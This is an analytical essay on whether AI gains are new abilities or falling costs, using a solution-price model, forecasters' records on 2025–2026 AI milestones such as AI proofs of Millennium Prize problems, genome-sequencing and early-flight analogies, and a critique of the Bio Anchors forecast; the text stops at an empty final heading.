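# Surprise in AI progress: new abilities or falling costs?

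## Two ways to describe a gain in AI ability

Artificial intelligence has often reached milestones years before forecasters expected it to. Such a gain can be described in two ways. One is that AI acquired a new ability, which it could not have shown shortly before on any realistic budget. The other is that an ability it already had, or very nearly had, became cheaper faster than people expected. Both descriptions fit what AI does today, but they differ on whether a much larger budget would have produced the same result a year or two earlier. The difference affects how much warning people get of the next gain, because whoever first pays for an expensive ability can see it before it becomes cheap.

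The most striking cases came from mathematics in 2026. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the AI company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The forecast date on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, was in the 2040s in July and near 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz, who gives these dates in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), warns that many forecasters seldom revise their numbers, so the site's date probably lagged behind their real opinion.

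The costs of AI results in mathematics differed by a factor of thousands in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) contains ten results on long-standing open problems. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company said the computing that found all ten would have cost roughly $2,000 at public prices. Five weeks later, OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. Company executives said this cost "millions of dollars", Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

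### The terms

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, which an automatic process has adjusted to fit data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The relevant models here are mostly language models, which read and produce text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies charge by the token, so an outsider can estimate the dollar cost of a proof. OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and several other problems. The programmer Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, priced these at $15 million, using the public rate for the company's GPT-6 Astra model. Navier–Stokes alone took about 130 billion tokens, or $6.5 million at the same rate. OpenAI's real cost may be quite different, because it used an unreleased model.

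The developer pays once for training compute, the computing work that goes into making a model. Running the finished model takes inference compute, which somebody pays for with every question. Extra inference compute can allow longer reasoning, more attempts at one problem, or more copies of the model working at the same time. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes a step, such as running a program or searching a file, reads the result and chooses the next step. Agents can also work in groups. Roughly 10,000 took part in the Navier–Stokes effort and reached their solution in about 88 hours.

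A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, used to compare models from different companies and dates. A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median is usually the middle of its members' dates. A forecaster whose median is 2035 thinks there is a 50% chance the event will happen earlier, so one event happening early doesn't prove the forecaster wrong, though a long run of early events would.

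### Chance, money and date

The statement "AI can do X" leaves out how often AI succeeds, at what cost, and when. Some measures include part of this information. The evaluation group METR, for instance, reports the length of task that a model completes with 50% probability, which specifies the success rate. Fewer measures include the cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test made of puzzles. The paper argues that evaluators should publish such costs, because a score alone doesn't show whether a gain came from a better method or from more spending.

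For a fixed task, such as proving a particular theorem, let P(t, b) be the probability that a buyer who can spend up to b dollars on AI at date t gets a correct solution using the best models and methods available then. Raising b never lowers P, since the buyer can leave the extra money unspent. A later date rarely lowers it either, because old methods usually stay available. Someone who says that AI can do X means that P(t, b) is high for some date and budget, but usually doesn't specify either.

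The solution price turns this function into one sum for each date: the expected spending needed to get one correct solution, failed attempts included. Suppose the buyer spends b on an attempt, spends b again if it fails, and carries on until one works. If the attempts are independent, the average number needed is 1/P(t, b), so the average bill is b/P(t, b). A sensible buyer picks the size of attempt that makes this bill smallest, which gives the solution price S(t):

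S(t) = the minimum, over all b, of b / P(t, b)

If P(t, b) is zero for every b, the price is infinite. The spending ceiling, C(t), is the most anyone is willing to spend on the task at date t. Solutions start to appear around the time S(t) no longer exceeds C(t).

In an invented example, a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries at $50 a try, so its solution price is $500,000. Its successor solves the problem once in 20 tries at $100 a try, so its solution price is $2,000. A university group with $10,000 could have bought 200 tries of the older model, for about a 2% chance of success. With the newer model, the same budget gives the group a more than 99% chance. To the group, the problem seems to go from impossible to easy, while a company that was always willing to pay $1 million sees the price fall by a factor of 250. The group also could not have distinguished the older model from one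 with no chance of solving the problem, because it should expect 200 failures in a row from either.

Including failed attempts can greatly change the cost per solution. OpenAI's $2,000 for ten results works out to $200 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it tried without success. If it had run its model on a hundred problems at an average of $200 each and solved ten, each solution would have cost $2,000 on average.

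The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is its weakest point. A model that fails through bad luck may succeed on another try, but one that lacks an idea the proof requires will keep failing for the same reason. From outside, both look like a low success rate. Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise a correct solution. Lean can check proofs, but few other kinds of work have a check as reliable.

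### The two readings

A gain in AI ability can be described as a breakthrough, in which the solution price went from effectively unlimited to finite, or as a cost reduction, in which the price was already finite and fell. Few people hold either view about all AI progress, and the descriptions work better when applied to one gain at a time.

The word "effectively" is needed because the solution price of a provable theorem is never strictly infinite. A program that lists every possible string of symbols and checks each one will eventually reach any proof that exists. For a proof of any interesting length, however, this search would cost many times the world's wealth, and nobody would call that an ability. The breakthrough reading therefore depends on a judgement about how much spending is realistic. That judgement is easy when the earlier price exceeded the world's yearly output, but much harder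 when it was, say, $10 billion. The largest technology companies could afford that, though it is far more than anyone has paid for a theorem.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes much the same distinction in an economic model of AI research. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency as AI's output on those tasks per unit of inference compute. In the model, AI contributes nothing to a task outside that share, however much compute is used. Adding a task to the share is a breakthrough in the sense above, while raising efficiency reduces the compute needed for work that AI could already do.

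Some gains count as either breakthroughs or cost reductions, depending on whether the price includes training. In 2025, a buyer limited to existing models might have had no chance of proving a given theorem at any price, while a laboratory willing to train a much larger model might have had a fair chance. If AI later proves the theorem, that is a breakthrough if the price covers only running existing models, but a cost reduction if it also covers training new ones. Published figures such as the $2,000 cover only inference, as does most of the evidence, so "solution price" is best taken to mean the price of running existing models unless the budget explicitly includes training.

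An achievement can also come about because someone is willing to spend more. OpenAI spent more on the Navier–Stokes problem than the $1 million prize for solving it. By its own account, which Willison quotes, the company launched the effort after hearing rumours that two problems of this rank had been solved, and after a "step change" in the performance of its internal model. Willison wondered whether word of an unpublished solution might now be enough to prompt millions of dollars of spending. If so, the date of a result depends partly on when somebody decides to pay for it.

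### Gene sequencing and the first flight

The falling price of sequencing a human genome is the standard example of a cost reduction. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the first human genome sequence, which an international project finished in 2003, cost between $500 million and $1 billion. A second sequence that year would have cost about $50 million. A high-quality draft cost about $14 million in 2006 and less than $1,500 by late 2015. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the institute's figures, puts the cost at about $500 in 2022. Throughout those years, a laboratory with enough money could expect to get a genome sequenced.

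Samuel Langley's attempt at powered flight, by contrast, failed for lack of knowledge, not money. In 1898 Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, received a government grant of $51,000 to build an aircraft that could carry a person. It failed on October 7, 1903 and again on December 8, and the Wright brothers flew nine days later, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force recounts in *The Aerodrome*. The Wrights had spent less than $1,000 in all, about a seventieth of Langley's outlay, according to Grinder and Cooper (2017), in *Winning Without Subsidies*. Langley had taken a small model that flew and built it four times larger, without grasping how steeply the loads on the structure grow with size, a Smithsonian specialist explains in Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*. Spending more on the same design would not have fixed this.

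Neither example is a pure case. Langley's failure shows only that one large sum, spent by one man, did not produce flight. A government that had paid for fifty independent workshops in 1898 might have funded one like the Wrights', and on that view flight had a finite price some years before 1903.

In the sequencing record, by contrast, an invention caused the steepest fall in cost. In January 2008, NHGRI-funded centres switched from the older Sanger method to a new type of machine, and DataHub shows the cost per genome falling from around $3 million that month to around $750,000 by October. The same change could be described as a technical breakthrough or as a fall in cost.

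The task also changed. The first project had to map the genome before it could begin sequencing, and it produced a "finished" sequence with fewer than one error in 100,000 bases. Later laboratories have an easier job, because they mostly produce rougher drafts and line them up against that first sequence. The cost of a finished sequence fell less steeply, from about $50 million in 2003 to between $20 million and $25 million in 2006. NHGRI explains that its regular cost series also excludes the development of new sequencing technology, much as the $2,000 for ten theorems excludes the training of the model that found them.

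A fall in the price of one task can amount to a new ability to do another. Reading the genomes of a thousand people would have cost $50 billion at the 2003 price, which no funder would have paid. At $1,500 each, it costs $1.5 million, the size of an ordinary research grant. Many gains in AI can likewise be described as a lower cost for a single step or as a new ability to carry out a project that needs thousands of those steps.

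### What people expected and what the technology did

People can be surprised by a gain in AI ability even when the underlying progress is steady. If a solution price falls by the same factor every year, an observer who only notices solved problems will see nothing for years and then a sudden success when the price reaches the ceiling. A sudden drop in price can also be expected, as it presumably was by the staff who installed the new sequencing machines in January 2008.

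Even inventors can be badly wrong about when their invention will arrive. *Great Aviation Quotes* reprints Wilbur Wright's 1908 admission to a Paris audience that in 1901 he had told his brother men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew two years after he made that forecast. The size of his error reflects his state of mind in 1901. Finding out whether flight came by a jump or by steady steps requires looking at the gliders, engines and tests of the years between.

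*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, recounts a dinner conversation on the evening before the Riemann announcement. Someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. He advised against being sure of that and mentioned that AI had already proved a partial result towards the hypothesis. The two had different expectations of the same technology, but neither expectation is evidence of what an AI proof would have cost a year earlier.

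## What forecasters expected and what happened

Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, and their largest errors were in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of results with several groups' predictions. The general public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

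Much of the evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the panel's forecasts about famous mathematical problems, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives those about programming. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the length of task that AI can complete. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, also forecast task length in January 2026 and revised the forecast that March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

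| Forecasters and date | Question | Median forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | When will AI solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize rank? | About 2054 | September 2026 | Todd |
| 277 LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem? | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 | LEAP |
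| LEAP experts, November–December 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
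| Cotra, January 2026 | Longest software task that AI completes 50% of the time, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February 2026 | Cotra |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Date of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2040s | November 2026 | Mowshowitz |
| Metaculus users, November 2026 | The same | About 2035 | November 2026 | Mowshowitz |

### Mathematics

Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. The researchers in the December 2024 survey had all published at leading AI conferences, and their median date was about 28 years too late. Todd gave AI a 7% chance by December 2027 and blames the low estimate on two assumptions. He assumed that AI would take longer to master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, and that a model might solve such problems but still lack the original ideas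 that an open problem needs.

Todd predicted in August 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the LEAP panel expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw rapid progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

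The LEAP experts' 10% for 2027 is harder to fault, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Many who gave low numbers also pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so they were partly forecasting how quickly the institute would act. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving AI at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter giving it 10% or less. Such disagreement is typical of the panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

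The LEAP sceptics mostly wrote that AI lacked the necessary ability. Some thought these problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or that AI needed "entirely new architectures". One specialist thought AI could get new results only where they "would be very easy for top working mathematicians". The optimists cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. They also cited a January 2025 statement by DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the seven problems. LEAP's summary of these reasons contains no argument about the cost of a proof.

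Out-of-date entries probably exaggerate the error in the Metaculus dates for the Riemann hypothesis. Other Metaculus forecasts depended on narrow wording or few forecasters. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. At one point the median was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. In Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 223 forecasters put the chance at 40%. They evidently thought AI might well solve the next problem before human mathematicians did, whatever date they expected.

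Within about a week of the Riemann proof's release, the odds on one prediction market that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz called the rise an overreaction, though he also thought 5% had been too low.

### Programming, task length and revenue

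LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The LEAP experts expected AI to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% at about the time the survey closed, in December 2025, and according to Todd, the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

These percentages come from a set that then contained only 15 problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The panel clearly expected too little, but the size of its error is uncertain because each extra problem adds almost seven percentage points.

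METR's time horizon measures the length of a task by the hours a skilled person would need. When the LEAP survey on this measure opened on April 20, 2026, the horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median forecast for the end of December was only 18 minutes longer.

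In January, Cotra forecast that the 50% horizon, then about five hours, would reach 24 hours by December, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Continuing that trend would have given somewhat under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because progress might have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

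The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Cotra gave more weight to the model's results on individual tasks. It could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

Cotra had also chosen ten more varied milestones for 2026, giving five of them an 80% chance and the other five 20%. If those probabilities were right, about five of the ten should happen by the end of the year. Cotra reviewed them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest Olympiad problem. It had probably produced a passable visual novel, and had met the milestone of a paper for a top mathematics journal "in spirit". Four out of ten by August is slightly ahead of schedule. Cotra judged mathematics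 well ahead of the forecast, and logistics and video roughly on track.

Revenue grew faster than even very bullish forecasters expected. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project, projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at about $65 billion. Progress on most other measures was slower than the scenario projected, and Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace.

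### Where forecasters were close

A survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, produced much better forecasts. Its 421 respondents answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. The benchmark questions all had the same form as this one from AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025): "What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?" Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later compared the answers with the results.

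| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults and requests from real software projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
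| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The group was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too optimistic about a third. Its largest error was on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that respondents neglected the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. AI Digest had also given them an outdated best score of 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

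Timing explains much of the forecasts' accuracy on FrontierMath. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave higher forecasts.

AI Digest recruited its survey respondents mainly through its own newsletter and social media, and they were not typical. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the true figure for December 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. The low starting figure explains only some of the gap. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a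 year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters also made overestimates. The same respondents thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Three members of the AI Futures Project who did well overall did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they expected too much of AI, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. During 2025, Metaculus users pushed back their predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. By February 2026, they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*.

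### Earlier forecasts

Forecasters had underestimated AI at mathematics before. In August 2021, a group commissioned by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, would be about 13% by mid-2022. It reached 50%. Around the start of 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their odds that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

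The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this result and three benchmark scores, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the experts 24.6%.

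The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So these forecasters did not simply assume that all technology moves slowly. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

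### How far the pattern extends

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone expected too little depends partly on which questions people ask. Forecasters need questions with clear answers, and AI is often best at tasks that have them. Cotra says she chose the ten milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI. In August 2026, AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests, one of the less clearly specified tasks on the list.

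Selection is a weaker explanation for mathematics. Yudkowsky argues, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of very advanced AI. Before November 2026, a sceptic could still say that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it.

Reviewing forecasts early also makes them look too slow. A review in October will find underestimates first, because AI can pass a forecast for the end of 2026 at any time during the year, but the forecast can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. Cotra's reviews in March and August have the same problem. But early review cannot explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, where the score in September 2026 was almost what Todd had predicted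 for 2030.

The misses are also not independent of one another. Epoch AI notes that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who did this on ten benchmarks would have missed on all of them because of a single mistake.

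Todd also has a stake in the answer. In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused it of repeating company hype. The new review concludes that the article was too cautious. But Todd reports embarrassing errors, such as the 7% forecast, and other people collected most of the numbers.

Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. This was fairly easy to predict, since both usually change slowly. But forecasters who expected small economic effects because they expected weak AI were right for the wrong reason. AI improved more than they expected, and each improvement affected the economy less than they expected.

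Overall, the evidence supports Todd on mathematics, revenue and many technical benchmarks, though mainly for people outside the most bullish circles. Even within those circles, some forecasters have since moved their dates earlier again, including Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

### Few questions about price

Hardly any of these forecasters had to predict what an achievement would cost. The benchmark questions were about the best score, no matter how much a company spent to get it. But AI Digest did limit the number of attempts on SWE-bench Verified. It rejected o3's score of 71.7% because the model had five tries at each problem, and human programmers normally can't check their work against the hidden tests used to pick out the successful try.

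Some definitions of very advanced AI include price. In 2026, LEAP asked experts when AGI would arrive, defining it as a system that outperforms strong professionals at most non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Their median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Because the experts gave one date for both conditions, their forecasts don't show whether they expected the ability or the affordable price to come last.

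One of Cotra's milestones, organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, accidentally raised the same difficulty. She thought AI agents might already manage it, but only with more preparation and spending on inference than a parent would want. The question didn't specify a budget, so she marked the result as unclear.

The 2022 tournament was an exception, with questions on the price of computing power, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard. These questions mattered because they matched the inputs of the best-known attempt to estimate from its cost when advanced AI will arrive. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

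### Bio Anchors, a forecast built on cost

Cotra published that attempt, often called Bio Anchors, in 2020 while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. It tried to predict when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra started with the amount of computation a human brain performs. She then estimated how much computing it would take, with 2020 methods, to train an artificial network that performs as much. Because nobody knew the right comparison, she combined several estimates, ranging from the brain's computation over short tasks to that of all animals over evolutionary history.

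The rest is a comparison of price with budget. Let R be the number of arithmetic operations that training would need with 2020 methods. Let H(t) be the number of operations a dollar buys in year t, and let A(t) be the factor by which better methods have reduced the number needed since 2020. The cost of training is then

R / (H(t) × A(t))

and transformative AI becomes affordable when this cost falls to the most that anyone will spend on a single training run. This has the same form as comparing a solution price with a spending ceiling, except that the price covers training a model instead of running one. Cotra's median date was about 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

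By 2026 both dates looked late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander traces the error mainly to A(t). He relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of recorded growth with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023. They expected effective compute, which is computing adjusted for better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They assumed that methods would improve by about 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%, a tripling.

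The rate of algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall, measured in logarithms because growth rates multiply. Effective compute was assumed to grow 3.6-fold a year, with algorithmic progress contributing a factor of 1.3. That leaves about 2.8 for growth in computing itself, which was really 3.6. At the assumed rate, effective compute takes about 22 years to grow a trillionfold, and at the actual rate it takes about 12. Crox put the recorded rates into Davidson's version and got a date of 2030.

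Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computing needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved about every 16 months, equivalent to an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve a vague, general ability than a score on a narrow test.

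Later research suggested the opposite, that methods improve fastest on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy gains. AlexNet's task had become an easy one. If Cotra had used the published figure unchanged, her error in the algorithmic rate would have been just under a third smaller.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did better on this input and worse on others. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their median answers into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected the computing needed for image classification to halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra had assumed two to 3.5 years for transformative AI. But they expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5, and the price of computing to fall more slowly than she had assumed. With these inputs, the model gave a date of around 2090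 for transformative AI. By 2023, the most expensive training run had cost more than the $35 million they had forecast for 2024.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less charitable explanation for Cotra's late date: social pressure may have more or less fixed a respectable-sounding answer, and Cotra would have offset a higher figure for algorithmic progress by changing other inputs. Alexander replied that Cotra had used practically the only study available and that the other inputs had held up well. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update shortened the forecast through about five changes, none of which simply raised the algorithmic rate, so other reasonable choices had been available all along. Neither side can settle this from the published model.

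Alexander also considers whether a better analysis would have caught the problem. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had criticised the model in 2022 for treating rates such as algorithmic progress as single fixed numbers, when they were uncertain and could change. Partly for this reason, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect. The model's growth rate has proved wrong, but the date of transformative AI is still unknown.

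Yudkowsky had objected in advance that some new method would make Cotra's whole calculation irrelevant. Cotra had allowed for something similar by distinguishing steady improvements in efficiency from "breakthrough" progress, which makes practically impossible training feasible. The rate she underestimated was that of steady improvement. Alexander argues that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described has occurred, and that AI improved along the path Cotra laid out, only faster.

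That verdict depends partly on the unit of measurement. Effective compute treats every better method as a reduction in the compute needed, so an idea that let models do something new would also appear as a saving. Bio Anchors also covered only training, and left out the extra compute that models began to use around 2024 to reason at length before answering. Alexander counts that shift as one of only two sharp changes in the recent history of AI.

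## Being wrong about the date and being wrong about the price

Bio Anchors used beliefs about cost to forecast a date. Reversing the calculation turns a forecast date and an assumption about how fast prices fall into the price the forecaster would have had to expect.

A timing surprise is the gap between the forecast date of an achievement and its actual date. A cost surprise is the gap between the solution price expected for a given date and the actual price. Because these prices change by large factors, the cost surprise is easiest to state as a ratio. Someone who expects a proof to cost $1 million and sees it cost $10,000 has a cost surprise of 100.

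### From a price to a date

Suppose the solution price S(t) falls by the same proportion every year, while the spending ceiling C(t) rises by the same proportion every year:

S(t) = c0 · exp(−g·t)

C(t) = B0 · exp(s·t)

Here t is the number of years since the forecast, c0 and B0 are the price and ceiling on that day, and g and s are their rates of change. If the price falls to a fifth of its level each year, g is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.6. If the ceiling stays flat, s is zero. AI first solves the task at the time T when the price has come down to the ceiling. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

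T = ln(c0/B0) / (g + s)

If a proof costs 125 times the most anyone will pay for it, and its price falls fivefold a year while the most anyone will pay stays the same, someone will pay to produce it in three years.

A forecaster can therefore miss the date by misjudging the starting price, how fast it falls, or how much people will spend. If only the starting price is wrong, and is too high by a factor k, the forecast will be late by ln(k)/(g + s) years. Equivalently, a forecast that is late by ΔT years implies a cost surprise of

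k = exp((g + s) · ΔT)

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Metaculus users' median forecast of December 2035 for an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem was about nine years late. If prices fall fivefold a year and the spending ceiling stays flat, a nine-year error is equivalent to misjudging the starting price by a factor of about 2 million (5⁹). If prices fall tenfold a year, the factor is a billion. If the ceiling also triples every year, the factor in the fivefold case rises to 38 billion.

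Fast progress also turns large errors about price into small errors about dates. If prices fall tenfold a year, a forecaster who is wrong about the price by a factor of 1,000 misses the date by only three years. If only hardware improved, getting about 30% cheaper a year for the same performance, the same forecaster would miss the date by 19 years.

A forecaster who misjudges how much people will spend can get the date wrong by years without being wrong about the technology. Willison estimated that the Navier–Stokes proof cost $6.5 million at public prices. A forecaster who knew that price but thought nobody would spend more than $10,000 on one problem would have predicted a solution around September 2030, four years too late.

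Todd says he misjudged the rate of progress in his own benchmark forecasts. He had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Anyone who expects the next step to be from 10% to 12% will greatly underestimate progress.

The cause of a missed date is much easier to find when the forecaster wrote down the inputs, as Cotra did. Most forecasts of AI milestones consist of just a date or a probability, perhaps with a few sentences of reasons.

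### The 2054 forecast in dollars

OpenAI announced its proof on September 8, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The survey 21 months earlier had a median of 2054, so it missed by 27 to 28 years. If prices fall fivefold a year and the ceiling is flat, the starting price would have been wrong by a factor of about 10 to the 19th power. With a price of $6.5 million, the researchers would have had to expect a Navier–Stokes proof to cost about 10 to the 26th power dollars in September 2026, roughly a trillion times the world's yearly output.

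If the researchers had the starting price right and only the rate wrong, their combined rate was about 17 times too low, because they expected a wait of almost 30 years and it was less than two. They would have expected prices to fall by about 9% a year rather than fivefold. On these assumptions, a proof would have cost about $110 million in December 2024, and the researchers would have expected it to cost about $90 million in September 2026, which is only 14 times the actual cost.

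The same missed date could therefore mean that forecasters misjudged the cost by a factor of 14 or by a factor of 10^19. Someone who knows only the date cannot tell which is closer.

Misjudged willingness to spend cannot explain this miss, because on its own it would require researchers to have expected a spending limit of less than a trillionth of a dollar. The survey's wording probably ruled it out as well. The 2024 survey belongs to the same series as the 2023 edition (Katja Grace, AI Impacts' *FAQ*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 edition counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year "if they chose to". Respondents were told to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to. This definition also lets the laboratory train a new model, so it covers more than the price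 of running existing ones.

### Whether anyone expected such a price

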